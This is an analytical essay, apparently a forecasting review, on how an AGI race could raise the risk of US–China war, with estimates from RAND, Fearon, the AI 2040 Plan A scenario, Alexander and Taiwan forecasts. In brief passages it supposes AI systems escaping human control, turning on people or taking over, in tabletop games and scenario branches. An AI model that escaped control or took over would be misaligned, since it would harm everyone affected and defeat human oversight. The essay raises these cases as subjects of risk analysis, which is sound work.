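Delaney multiplies his credences on the assumption that the three claims are "largely independent". He doesn't need this assumption if his 60% is the chance of American retreat after an effective Chinese attack, because the multiplication is then correct however closely the claims are connected. The assumption matters if the 60% describes how ready the United States is to retreat in general, because a Chinese attack would then be evidence about whether China is facing an American government that is likely to retreat. Delaney suggests such a connection himself when he notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate strongly.

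Suppose there is a 60% chance that the US government would back down if attacked and a 40% chance that it would not, and that Chinese intelligence can partly tell which. If China fears for its power, it makes an effective attack 80% of the time against a government that would back down and 30% of the time against one that would not. The chance of an effective attack, given that fear, is still 60% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), so the overall chance remains 42%. But a larger share of attacks now falls on a government that would back down, so the chance of an attack followed by retreat rises from 25% to 34%, and the chance of an attack without retreat falls from 17% to 8%.

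Delaney's caveat therefore means the 17% is too high, by an amount that depends on how well China can predict American behavior. If China cannot predict it at all, the caveat does not change the 17%. The commenter who called the three claims "very highly correlated" gave a different reason, that China would keep up its cyberattacks mainly if they were working. This would also make attacks and an American slowdown occur together more often than the multiplication implies.

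However, a smaller branch does not necessarily mean a smaller risk of war. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) examined a dispute among political scientists about how often threats made during a crisis prevent an attack. One team counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Another accepted only ten of those crises as genuine tests, largely because it doubted that the threats in the others were serious, and found at most two successes. Fearon argued that few successes should be expected if countries choose their crises. A country that starts a crisis against an opponent it expects to resist must want something badly, so even a believable threat is unlikely to stop it.

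By the same logic, a Chinese government that attacked the United States expecting it to fight back would be unusually determined, and neither side would be likely to back down. If the probability of the branch falls from 17% to 8% but the chance of war within it doubles from 25% to 50%, it still adds about 4 percentage points to the risk of war.

Another connection could raise the 17%. The attacks most likely to cause a six-month delay are also the most destructive, and a president would find it harder to back down after missiles had killed Americans than after a cyberattack. If the chance of backing down after an effective attack is 45% rather than Delaney's 60%, the 17% becomes 23%. Delaney may have already allowed for this, but he does not give separate figures for mild and severe attacks.

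These connections also make both ends of the sensitivity table's range unlikely if China can guess what the United States will do. Reaching 43% requires China to attack more often while the United States becomes less willing to retreat, and reaching 4% requires China to attack less often while the United States becomes more willing.

The more likely changes move the two credences in the same direction, so their effects partly cancel out. Delaney's suggestions for people who would rather see the United States race include a credible American commitment to severe retaliation. If this cut both the chance of effective attacks and the chance of retreat from 60% to 40%, the overall chance of effective attacks would fall from 42% to 28%, and that of attacks followed by retreat from 25% to 11%. The chance of attacks without retreat would stay at 17% (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6), but the United States would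 already have committed to answering them with force.

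## Security analysts on preventive attack

Delaney's breakdown starts with China attacking to delay an American superintelligence it fears. In a May 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash asked more broadly whether the prospect of AGI could tempt governments into war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also thought a country more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches much the same conclusions.

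### Four things a government would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash ask what continued rapid progress toward AGI would mean for international stability. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables they think matter most. The table restates each variable as beliefs that would push a leader toward or away from an attack. Several of the entries on restraint are the reverse of the belief that favors attack.

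| Variable | Beliefs that favor attack | Beliefs that favor restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly, and the first country to have it will stay ahead | AI will spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaving time to catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | The rival's program depends on a few vulnerable data centers | The rival has many data centers, dispersed and hardened, with spare capacity |
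| Cost of an attack | The fighting can stay limited | An attack would lead to general war |
| Inevitability of conflict | The rival will attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger | The rival will leave us alone even when it is stronger |

Burdette and Demelash say only that leaders who hold all four beliefs that favor attack might "roll the iron dice". If each belief had a 50% chance of taking hold, given that the others had, leaders would hold all four about 6% of the time. At 80% each, the figure would be 41%. Someone who accepts this framework and still calls war improbable must therefore think at least one of the beliefs is quite unlikely, or expect most leaders who hold all four not to attack.

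Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. This creates a real dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. But Clark gives too much weight to one row of the table. A president could be entirely convinced of AGI's power and still doubt that bombing a rival's data centers would work or that the war would stay small.

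### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Most of the scenarios focus on the risk that China will attack because it is behind. Burdette and Demelash's comparison suggests there is more reason to worry about an attack by the United States if it already has AGI and sees that China is about to get it.

The commitment problem applies to the leading country too, because its monopoly weakens once a rival starts to catch up. Other plausible reasons for the difference are that a country with AGI knows the technology works and may have better weapons to attack with, while a country without it has to guess how great the danger is.

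The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this view. Governments do use force to keep rivals from getting a powerful weapon, but mainly when the rival is weak. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three countries attacked could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States held back against stronger opponents. It let the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, and it considered attacking China's nuclear program before letting China test a bomb in 1964. China can now retaliate far more heavily than it could then.

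An Argentine university has posted the abstract of another paper that draws on the same kind of history, listing it as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. The paper warns that incentives for preventive action could make relations tense both before and after AGI emerges. A forecast that stops when the first country gets AGI would leave out the period after that, which Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous.

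Their comparison also exposes a gap in the American promises that Patell and Guest propose. They want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. An American government could keep such a promise and still bomb a Chinese data center to protect its lead.

### What number "low" could stand for

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "highly unlikely" 10% to 20%, and a "remote chance" at most 5%. "Low in absolute terms" is not on the scale. Few people would use it for a risk above 20%, so the phrase implies a rough upper limit but not a best estimate.

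The judgment behind this limit has no date and applies only if progress toward AGI stays rapid. It also covers only preventive wars over AGI, so the chance of a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons would add to the total.

The comparison ranks an attack to preserve a monopoly as more likely than an attack to prevent one, without giving the size of the difference. If an attack to prevent a monopoly had a 1% chance, an attack to preserve one could have a 2% or 10% chance.

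The working paper compares two kinds of preventive *war*, which the later version changes to two kinds of preventive *attack*. The later version describes only war as improbable, so that assessment does not extend to covert sabotage.

### Why superintelligence might not defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose 1995 model explains why a declining state might attack, doubts that AGI would put a nuclear power in that position. He makes this argument in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed the enemy's weapons or a perfect defense against the ones that survived, and Fearon thinks AGI will provide neither.

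Each task is extremely complex, and no country can test its solution in realistic conditions before relying on it. The defender also has many inexpensive ways to spoil the attack, such as building decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks (air-gapping) and finding other ways to deliver a bomb.

These countermeasures weaken each method by which Situational Awareness expects superintelligence to defeat a nuclear arsenal. A sensor that finds every mobile launcher must also tell real launchers from decoys, and missile interceptors cannot stop a bomb that arrives by ship.

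A disarming strike requires a very high chance of success against each target. If an attacker has to destroy 200 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With a 99.9% chance for each, it rises to 82%. A government would want to know which figure applied before it risked its cities, but it could not find out without a realistic test. Failures would probably not be independent either, since one unexpected countermeasure might save dozens of launchers at once.

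If Fearon is right, even a country with enormous economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. That would remove the strongest motive for a Chinese attack, fear of the permanent loss of security that Katzke and Futerman describe. If China's deterrent survives, it may lose trade, influence and perhaps Taiwan by falling behind, but it would lose far more in a nuclear war. An American government with AGI would likewise have less to fear from a Chinese one.

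Some reasons to attack would remain. The fourth variable in Burdette and Demelash's framework includes excessive demands from a stronger rival, which the rival can make without being able to invade. Strategists also describe a stability–instability paradox, in which two countries that feel safe from all-out war become more willing to risk smaller clashes. Secure nuclear forces could therefore make all-out war less likely but make sabotage or a limited strike look safer.

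Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is, by hypothesis, something people cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They add that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it isn't evidence that a disarming strike would work. What a superintelligent defender could do is also unknown, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite work suggesting that AGI could make some nuclear weapons easier to protect. Fearon also argues that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons, which gives the other side time to adapt. This argument depends less on the limits of intelligence.

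Fearon worries less about great-power war than about the possibility that AGI could help individuals and small groups to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to undermine whole societies through mass subversion. His doubts about such a war are not evidence that these other dangers are small.

### When leaders are wrong about the danger

A Chinese leader who did not know or accept Fearon's argument might still attack. In the same volume from Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent.

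Patell and Guest divide the fear behind a preventive attack into three beliefs. An adversary would have to think that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to gain one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy the adversary's independence. If Chinese leaders gave the first a 50% chance, the second 30% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are true, they would see a 7.5% chance that all three are true (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). A preventive attack with a 10% risk of an equally disastrous nuclear war would then not be worth it, even if it were certain to stop the American program.

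A visible jump in American AI could reverse the calculation. If it raised the second figure from 30% to 90%, the danger would be 22.5%, more than twice the risk of attacking. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk in this case, and they suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do on AI itself. A government could reason this way even if its fear were mistaken. By the same arithmetic, promises have some value, because cutting the third figure from 50% to 20% would bring the danger back down to 9%.

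According to the paper that RAND summarizes, uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unknown size and date. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps regards a long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main danger, since each side may misjudge what the other has. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

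Rendall and colleagues think an unjustified fear of a first strike is most dangerous in a crisis, when it could make states "quick on the trigger". Burdette and Demelash study preventive war, in which a government attacks because it expects to be weaker in a few years. A government in a crisis may instead fear losing its weapons within hours, and might disperse its missiles, shorten the time it allows for checking a warning, or hand part of the launch decision to a machine. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision, and think such a system might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

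Burdette and Demelash also describe ways war could start without either side fearing a disarming strike. Governments can't count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so two rivals may each believe they are stronger and expect to win. One may enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already hacked its systems. Military AI could leave leaders less time to think, and leaders could trust its advice too much. Even if Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, these routes could make war overall considerably more likely.

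Rendall and colleagues do not predict preventive war, partly because AI research looks harmless from outside. Citing Burdette and Demelash, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over such an activity. Complacent leaders may underestimate the chance of losing control of AI, but they are also less likely to attack. Better public understanding of AI could therefore reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of an attack.

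### Routes to war without a probability

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at a less familiar danger, that smaller wars could draw in the great powers. They describe the direct route with a formula:

R(smaller wars) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation))

Kempkey and colleagues multiply four terms: the rate at which smaller wars occur, the share of those wars in which great powers back opposing sides, the share of those in which their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and the share in which efforts to calm things down fail. They call the product the probability of a great-power war given a smaller war. Because it includes the rate of smaller wars, it is better understood as the expected number of great-power wars in a given period.

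The paper never puts figures into the formula, and an invented example shows why that may be wise. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. If great powers took opposing sides in 5% of those conflicts each year, serious pressure to escalate arose in 2% of those cases, and de-escalation failed in 10% of the cases under pressure, the risk would be about 0.6% a year. Doubling all three percentages would raise it to 4.9%, and halving them would lower it to 0.08%. Reasonable people could easily disagree that much about each percentage, so their estimates of the risk could differ 64-fold.

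A second formula covers indirect effects by multiplying the instability that smaller wars cause by the normal rate of great-power crises and the chance that a crisis becomes a war. Smaller wars could raise these risks by spreading disinformation, prompting countries to switch patrons, or speeding up an arms race by giving armies a place to test military AI.

Kempkey and colleagues use the British scale to rate only the direction of these effects. When they call an increase "likely", they mean that a risk will probably rise, whether from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 10%. They state that they do not estimate the risk of great-power war.

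They also explain why history gives a poor starting figure. None of the smaller wars during the Cold War grew into a direct war between the superpowers, so a simple count gives a rate of zero. They think the risk was high but was continuously managed, sometimes barely successfully, by people who had hours to make decisions and reliable ways to communicate. AI could erode those conditions.

Rendall and colleagues avoid numbers for a similar reason. They think the effects of AGI on international relations are very hard to predict because nobody knows how the technology will develop or how societies will respond, and each affects the other. Burdette and Demelash's framework has the further difficulty that it depends on what future leaders will believe about a technology that does not yet exist. It can still show which beliefs matter, which may be enough for a government that wants to reduce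 the risk.

A policy can also make sense at almost any probability of war. Frelinger and Mueller assume in their Rideout strategy that an all-out race to AGI poses serious risks if each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They also assume that an adversary's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces could lead to aggression and escalation. They want to avoid "strategic disaster" whatever course AI takes, so they don't need to estimate how likely it is. If a war would cost $10 trillion, reducing its probability by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion, whether the starting risk was 3% or 40%. Readers can therefore infer little from their advice about how likely they think war is.

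The drawback of this caution is that later events can hardly prove a verbal judgment wrong. A decade without war would be compatible with a risk described as "low", "serious" or "very hard to predict".

### How the analysts compare with the scenarios

Burdette and Demelash, like Fearon, see less risk of conflict than the scenarios imply. Burdette and Demelash's "low" is below most of the 10% to 50% range that fits Aschenbrenner's wording, though his range also includes wars unrelated to AI. Fearon gives no probability, but he rejects the military premise that makes the race so dangerous in *Situational Awareness* and in Katzke and Futerman's reply.

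The others are harder to rank. Rendall and colleagues call a race "profoundly dangerous" and expect it to make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war, but they doubt that either country would launch a preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller see "serious" risks in an all-out race, which is no clearer than the "significant risk" of war in Katzke and Futerman's paper. Security specialists do not all agree that war over AGI is unlikely.

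Part of the difference comes from what each author takes as given. Suppose a RAND analyst and a scenario writer agree that war has a 30% chance if leaders hold all four beliefs that favor attack, and a 1% chance otherwise. The analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that leaders will come to hold all four, so the analyst's overall estimate is 3.9% (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01). The scenario begins after leaders have adopted these beliefs, so its writer's estimate is 30%. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost eight, even though the analyst and the writer agree on how leaders with given beliefs would behave. If leaders became much more convinced of AGI's importance and the analyst raised the 10% to 50%, the analyst's estimate of war would rise to 15.5%.

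## Scenarios with a later or slower takeoff

Even leaders who are convinced that AGI matters have less reason to attack if power shifts over a decade instead of a few months. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as its next scenario after *AI 2027*, describes a verified agreement between the United States and China that slows this shift by delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so the peaceful decade it describes doesn't show that the project expects one.

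### What happens without the agreement

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner must decide how to handle the race. Kokotajlo described the options in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Plan C gives up a few months of the American lead for safety, but not enough to let China win. Plan B adds sabotage to keep China from overtaking the US while American companies slow down. Plan S shuts AI development down, and Plan A is the agreement the team favors.

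The team also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D. In these, the United States won't let China verify US compliance with a deal, China finds that unacceptable, and the race continues. Under Plan B, the race turns into open conflict, with cyberattacks followed by strikes on physical infrastructure. By 2031, analysts expect China to reach superintelligence by the end of the year, so the president has to choose between letting broadly superhuman AIs take over and going to war.

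Kokotajlo ranks world war third among the five biggest problems with building superintelligence, below losing control of AI and a few people controlling it, and above unemployment and terrorism. He says most countries don't fear conquest by the United States today, although it has the strongest military and most of the world's AI computing power, but would have good reason to if it alone had superintelligence. Russia's president, for example, might fear that AI would invent a counter to his large nuclear arsenal "any month now". Kokotajlo's concern is therefore broader than a US–China war.

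Kokotajlo does not appear to have put a number on world war in the interview, but he gave three related estimates. The scenario team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if governments adopt it, he sees roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe". Under current conditions, he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people.

Only the second estimate puts an upper limit on the chance of war. If a war that ruined civilization counts as a total catastrophe, Kokotajlo must give it less than 15% under Plan A, since most of his worry there is about regulators approving a dangerous AI. A less destructive war could be more likely than that. His numbers set no limit for a world without the agreement, and his ranking doesn't help much because it reflects how much each problem worries him, not only how likely it is.

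### How the agreement would make war less likely

Under Plan A's four principles, the United States and China ban rapid intelligence explosions, publish what happens in the data centers that train AI, let other companies and countries catch up, and build new data centers so that the rival can destroy them if the agreement fails. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power.

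Under Plan A, neither side has to trust the other much. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander reports the team's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

The ban on intelligence explosions does the most to reduce the temptation to attack, and Fearon's model shows why. Suppose China would have an even chance of winning a war today, that this chance will eventually fall to 5%, and that both governments value next year 90% as much as this one. If the whole change comes within a year, the left side of Fearon's condition is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.5, or about 0.36. China then does better by attacking unless war would cost it more than about 35 times the yearly value of everything in dispute. If the same change takes ten years, at 4.5 percentage points a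 year, the left side is negative from the start (0.9 × 0.545 − 0.5), and the United States can offer China a bargain better than war.

Unequal growth could bring the problem back even without superintelligence. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years and could easily crush China. Governments in the scenario therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots.

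Kokotajlo adds that the agreement gives each country more to lose every year, because a breakdown would mean destroying the new data centers and falling back to the computing power of 2029. He thinks the agreement "mostly prevents" the extra risk of great-power war that comes from building superintelligence, but he doesn't claim that it prevents other wars.

The agreement is meant to end around 2040. Once researchers are very sure that AIs share human aims, governments give those AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Alexander wants to reach that point within a decade or two because arms agreements tend not to last. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would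 have about a 40% chance of collapsing within a decade.

### If the agreement collapses

The team's answer to a collapse is "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Each country could also put its new data centers within the other's reach, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese missiles hitting data centers in Northern Virginia could easily start a world war, and that troops seizing a building in Mongolia would be less likely to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the idea a version of MAIM. It is better informed than MAIM because both governments have agreed to it in advance and each can see what the other's data centers are doing.

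The threat may also be less believable, because a government that destroys its rival's computing power must expect to lose its own, which by the 2030s would support much of its economy. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be severe so that nobody uses the threat in a trade dispute. He also admits that other countries might be "too chicken" to act if an American company announced that it could build superintelligence safely and they thought the claim was probably true.

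The threat to destroy AI data centers weakens as more of the economy depends on them. Suppose a government will give up a share of its economy only to avoid at least an equal chance of losing everything. When AI data centers support 5% of the economy, a 5% risk from the rival's project is enough to justify destroying them. When they support half, the government will tolerate any risk below 50%.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that if nobody carries out the threat, the race resumes with far more computing power than before. In Kokotajlo's own example, companies that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 could be a month from it in 2033. Davidson is mainly concerned with AI takeover, but the objection also applies to war, because a rival with only a month to respond would have no time to move up an escalation ladder.

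Davidson would restrict the supply of chips instead and let software improve. If the race resumed, it would be slower because new data centers take time to build. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but notes that algorithmic progress cannot be reversed.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI could also end the agreement. He thinks both governments would probably stop sharing information, suspect each other of racing, and start to race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue when it is part of the central problem. The criticism is fair because the plan depends on controlling the supply of chips. Friedman also doubts that governments could go from immature prototypes to monitoring nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years. Kokotajlo thinks they could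 start at once by switching the chips off and sending people to check, and that monitored data centers could be running 6 to 18 months later, though the pause would be expensive.

### When China would want to sign

Kokotajlo believes Chinese leaders currently expect to win in the long run and so have little interest in a deal. He thinks they could change their minds if they come to fear losing control of AI, or if they realize that the American advantage in computing power will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives.

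Katzke and Futerman expect a country to consider attacking when it understands what superintelligence means and knows it is losing the race to build it. China would therefore be most willing to sign a deal at about the time it was most tempted to attack, and an American refusal would do the most harm then. Kokotajlo suspects that the United States, being ahead, is less likely than China to want a deal.

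He now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. China would take the request more seriously, and the regulation would help even if talks failed. It would also shrink the American lead, though he thinks only a little, because Chinese companies copy so much American work. Smuggling is another obstacle, because if the Chinese government doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it has no secret project, even if that is true.

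The team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, which give some evidence on whether governments would sign. In many games the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centers, but usually only after an AI had escaped, when it was too late. About ten games started from an informal agreement on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In the failures Kokotajlo described, either AI took over after a new American administration lifted the limits, or an American dictator divided the world with Xi Jinping. None was a US–China war. These ten or so games can't show how likely the agreement is, because the organizers assumed it had been reached, which is the hardest step.

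Even a very effective agreement changes the overall forecast only slightly if governments are unlikely to adopt it. If the chance of a great-power war were 20% without Plan A and 5% with it, the authors' estimate of a 5% to 20% chance of adoption would put the overall chance of war at about 17% to 19%.

### Alexander's percentages and what they cover

Alexander published a longer list of numbers in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. Three of them relate to conflict, and a reader could easily mistake any of these for a forecast of war.

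He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI crosses the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. By a pause he means slow, closely monitored training more than a complete halt. The estimate has no fixed date and allows for future disasters and changes of government that might make a deal easier. He gave talks only a 15% chance of success if they began right away at American request. The other 60% includes races that stay peaceful, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of war.

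Alexander's 40% is well above the 5% to 20% that *AI 2040* gives its own proposal, Plan A. Part of the gap may come from how much Plan A demands. Kokotajlo thinks its requirement to publish all research is probably the part least likely to happen, and a pause could count toward Alexander's estimate without it. But Kokotajlo also considers any major deal with China unlikely.

Alexander puts the chance that humanity destroys itself with nuclear weapons during a 30-year pause at 5%. He lists this as a risk of waiting, alongside 5% for biological weapons and 5% for social decline, and calls all three "fake numbers". Spread evenly, the nuclear risk is about 0.17% a year. It covers nuclear war between any countries, but only a war that destroys humanity, so his chance of some nuclear war in those 30 years must be at least as high and is probably much higher. The 5% also applies only if a pause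 happens and lasts. Given a 40% chance of a pause, the chance of a pause followed by nuclear self-destruction would be 2% (0.4 × 0.05) if every pause lasted 30 years, but Alexander thinks a pause might be much shorter.

His third figure is a 30% chance that, if AIs don't eliminate humanity, something else permanently limits what humanity can achieve. That could be a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, a biological weapon or a nuclear war, perhaps started by a country about to lose the race. He gives a 20% chance that the AIs that cross the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, so the whole category comes to about 24% (0.8 × 0.3). He doesn't say how much of that is nuclear war. A tenth of it would be 2.4%, and half would be 12%.

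Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. According to a footnote, these probabilities are conditional on no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause. They therefore don't indicate how likely he thinks war is, or imply that he expects peace until 2034.

### What starts the fighting in other slow scenarios

Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) over three Sundays as a central guess about how AI will develop. It splits into a fast and a slow takeoff after AI automates all coding at the leading companies in January 2033. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives policymakers five scenarios, each with two endings. They range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and the first, Plateau, is the slowest.

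| Scenario | What triggers conflict | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B in *AI 2040* | Talks fail and the United States sabotages Chinese AI | Cyberattacks, strikes on infrastructure and a decision about war in 2031 | Probably after AGI, before superintelligence |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | Nothing | No war between the countries, but AI escapes human control | Superintelligence arrives within months |
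| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | The United States expects to lose and steps up its sabotage | A blockade of Taiwan in late 2034, drone attacks and an American surrender in late 2035 | Starts at about the time of AGI and ends after superintelligence |
| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau, first ending | Nothing | Talk of an AI arms race fades | AGI never arrives |
| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau, second ending | Hackers remove the safeguards from an open model | A wave of cyberattacks, but no armed conflict | Before AGI |

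In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China blockades Taiwan in 2034. The United States is the country that falls behind, whereas in other scenarios it is usually China. China has far more robots and researchers, and its companies pay $500 for computing power that costs American companies $2,500. At a summit in late 2033, the two governments agree to limits on military AI. Both secretly break them, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing so.

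When American leaders conclude that they are losing, they become less careful about hiding their sabotage. China discovers it, blockades Taiwan and retaliates through its own spies. The blockade cuts the American supply of new AI chips by 40%, even though much of the production has already moved to the United States. Meanwhile, China automates AI research. By the spring of 2035 the United States is only about four months behind, but that is now an enormous gap in ability. The United States attacks Chinese data centers with drones and robots smuggled into the country, but fails to stop the final training run.

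The slow takeoff gives the countries time to fight. In the fast branch, automated research leads to superintelligence within a few months, and Chinese spies fail to steal the leading model in time. In the slow branch, the two sides sabotage each other for about a year, which delays both projects but leaves each side still worried about the other. The blockade in this branch is a response to American attacks rather than an attempt to control chip factories, so a forecaster who studied only China's plans for Taiwan would miss this route to war.

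China's superintelligence builds an air defense that can stop even intercontinental missiles, and the United States threatens strikes but then surrenders. The surrender is the weakest part of the story. One reader shared Fearon's doubts about perfect defenses and added that such a defense would also have to stop biological weapons. If they are right, the United States could have held out, and the crisis would have ended in a standoff or something much worse.

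Dean gives no probability for the slow branch, but advises other scenario writers to branch at the 30th and 70th percentiles of their own estimates of takeoff speed, which gives two examples from a wide range. After finishing the story, Dean came to think China would probably take longer to master advanced chipmaking, and now gives the story's schedule about a 30% chance instead of 50%. This delay makes the war in the story less likely, because the US begins its sabotage in response to China pulling ahead. But it could make a Chinese attack more likely, because China would then be behind.

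Plateau removes the motive for either attack because AI companies run out of good training data, progress slows, and by 2027 defense analysts no longer expect AI to provide a decisive military advantage. In Plateau's second ending, criminals use the altered model to hack businesses and local governments, and the major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. The worst incident compromises thousands of American servers, and the United States responds by shutting down infected systems at a cost of billions of dollars.

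Plateau depicts a world in which nobody has a reason to fight over AI. The trade war between the United States and China continues, and the story does not settle their dispute over Taiwan.

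## Comparison with ordinary forecasts of war over Taiwan

Forecasters and regional experts have estimated the chance of a war over Taiwan since well before AGI was part of the discussion. Their forecasts are a useful baseline for the AI scenarios, but only where the event, date and condition match.

### What forecasters and experts expect

The broadest baseline is a Metaculus question, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021). The estimate was 9% in December 2024, with a middle range of 5% to 20%. By mid-November 2025, it was 15%, based on 575 forecasters. It rose by two-thirds in about a year without any such war, so the date matters when quoting it.

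A second question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* by casens (2022), covers only a Chinese invasion of the island. Its 886 forecasters gave a 10% chance by 2028, also in mid-November 2025. "By 2028" means before 2028 begins, since Metaculus had already settled the 2025 version as "No". An invasion counts if the Associated Press and the New York Times both report one, or if at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel deploy to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. On a separate question about blockades, forecasters gave a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035, though only 90 people had answered.

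Surveys of experts produce higher numbers, but these are shares of respondents who expect an attack, not estimates of its probability. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists conducted in November and December 2025. Seventy percent agreed that China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. If the 70% who agreed thought the chance was 60%, and the others thought it was 20%, the average estimate would be 48%.

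More than 40% of the same respondents expected a world war within the decade. Of those, 43% (about one in six of all respondents) thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

A survey can also show whether experts think a risk has risen or fallen without showing how large they think it is. For *Surveying the Experts* (2026), Lin, Hart and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies polled 79 China experts and former American officials in December 2025. Of these, 41% thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, and 24% thought it was lower. An expert whose estimate had risen from 1% to 2% would give the same answer as one whose estimate had risen from 20% to 40%.

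Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in November 2025 rated a crisis between China and Taiwan during 2026 at least 50% likely, though a crisis can end without fighting. They gave 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios a chance of 50% or more, so the rating hardly distinguishes Taiwan from the other scenarios.

Experts and forecasters have disagreed about this risk before. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts published between 2013 and 2023. It found that many experts thought China was likely to use some force within ten years, while forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low. The gap is partly due to the groups judging different events, since "some use of force" need not be an invasion.

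### Putting different dates on one scale

Forecasts with different end dates become easier to compare as yearly rates. If the chance over n years is P, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

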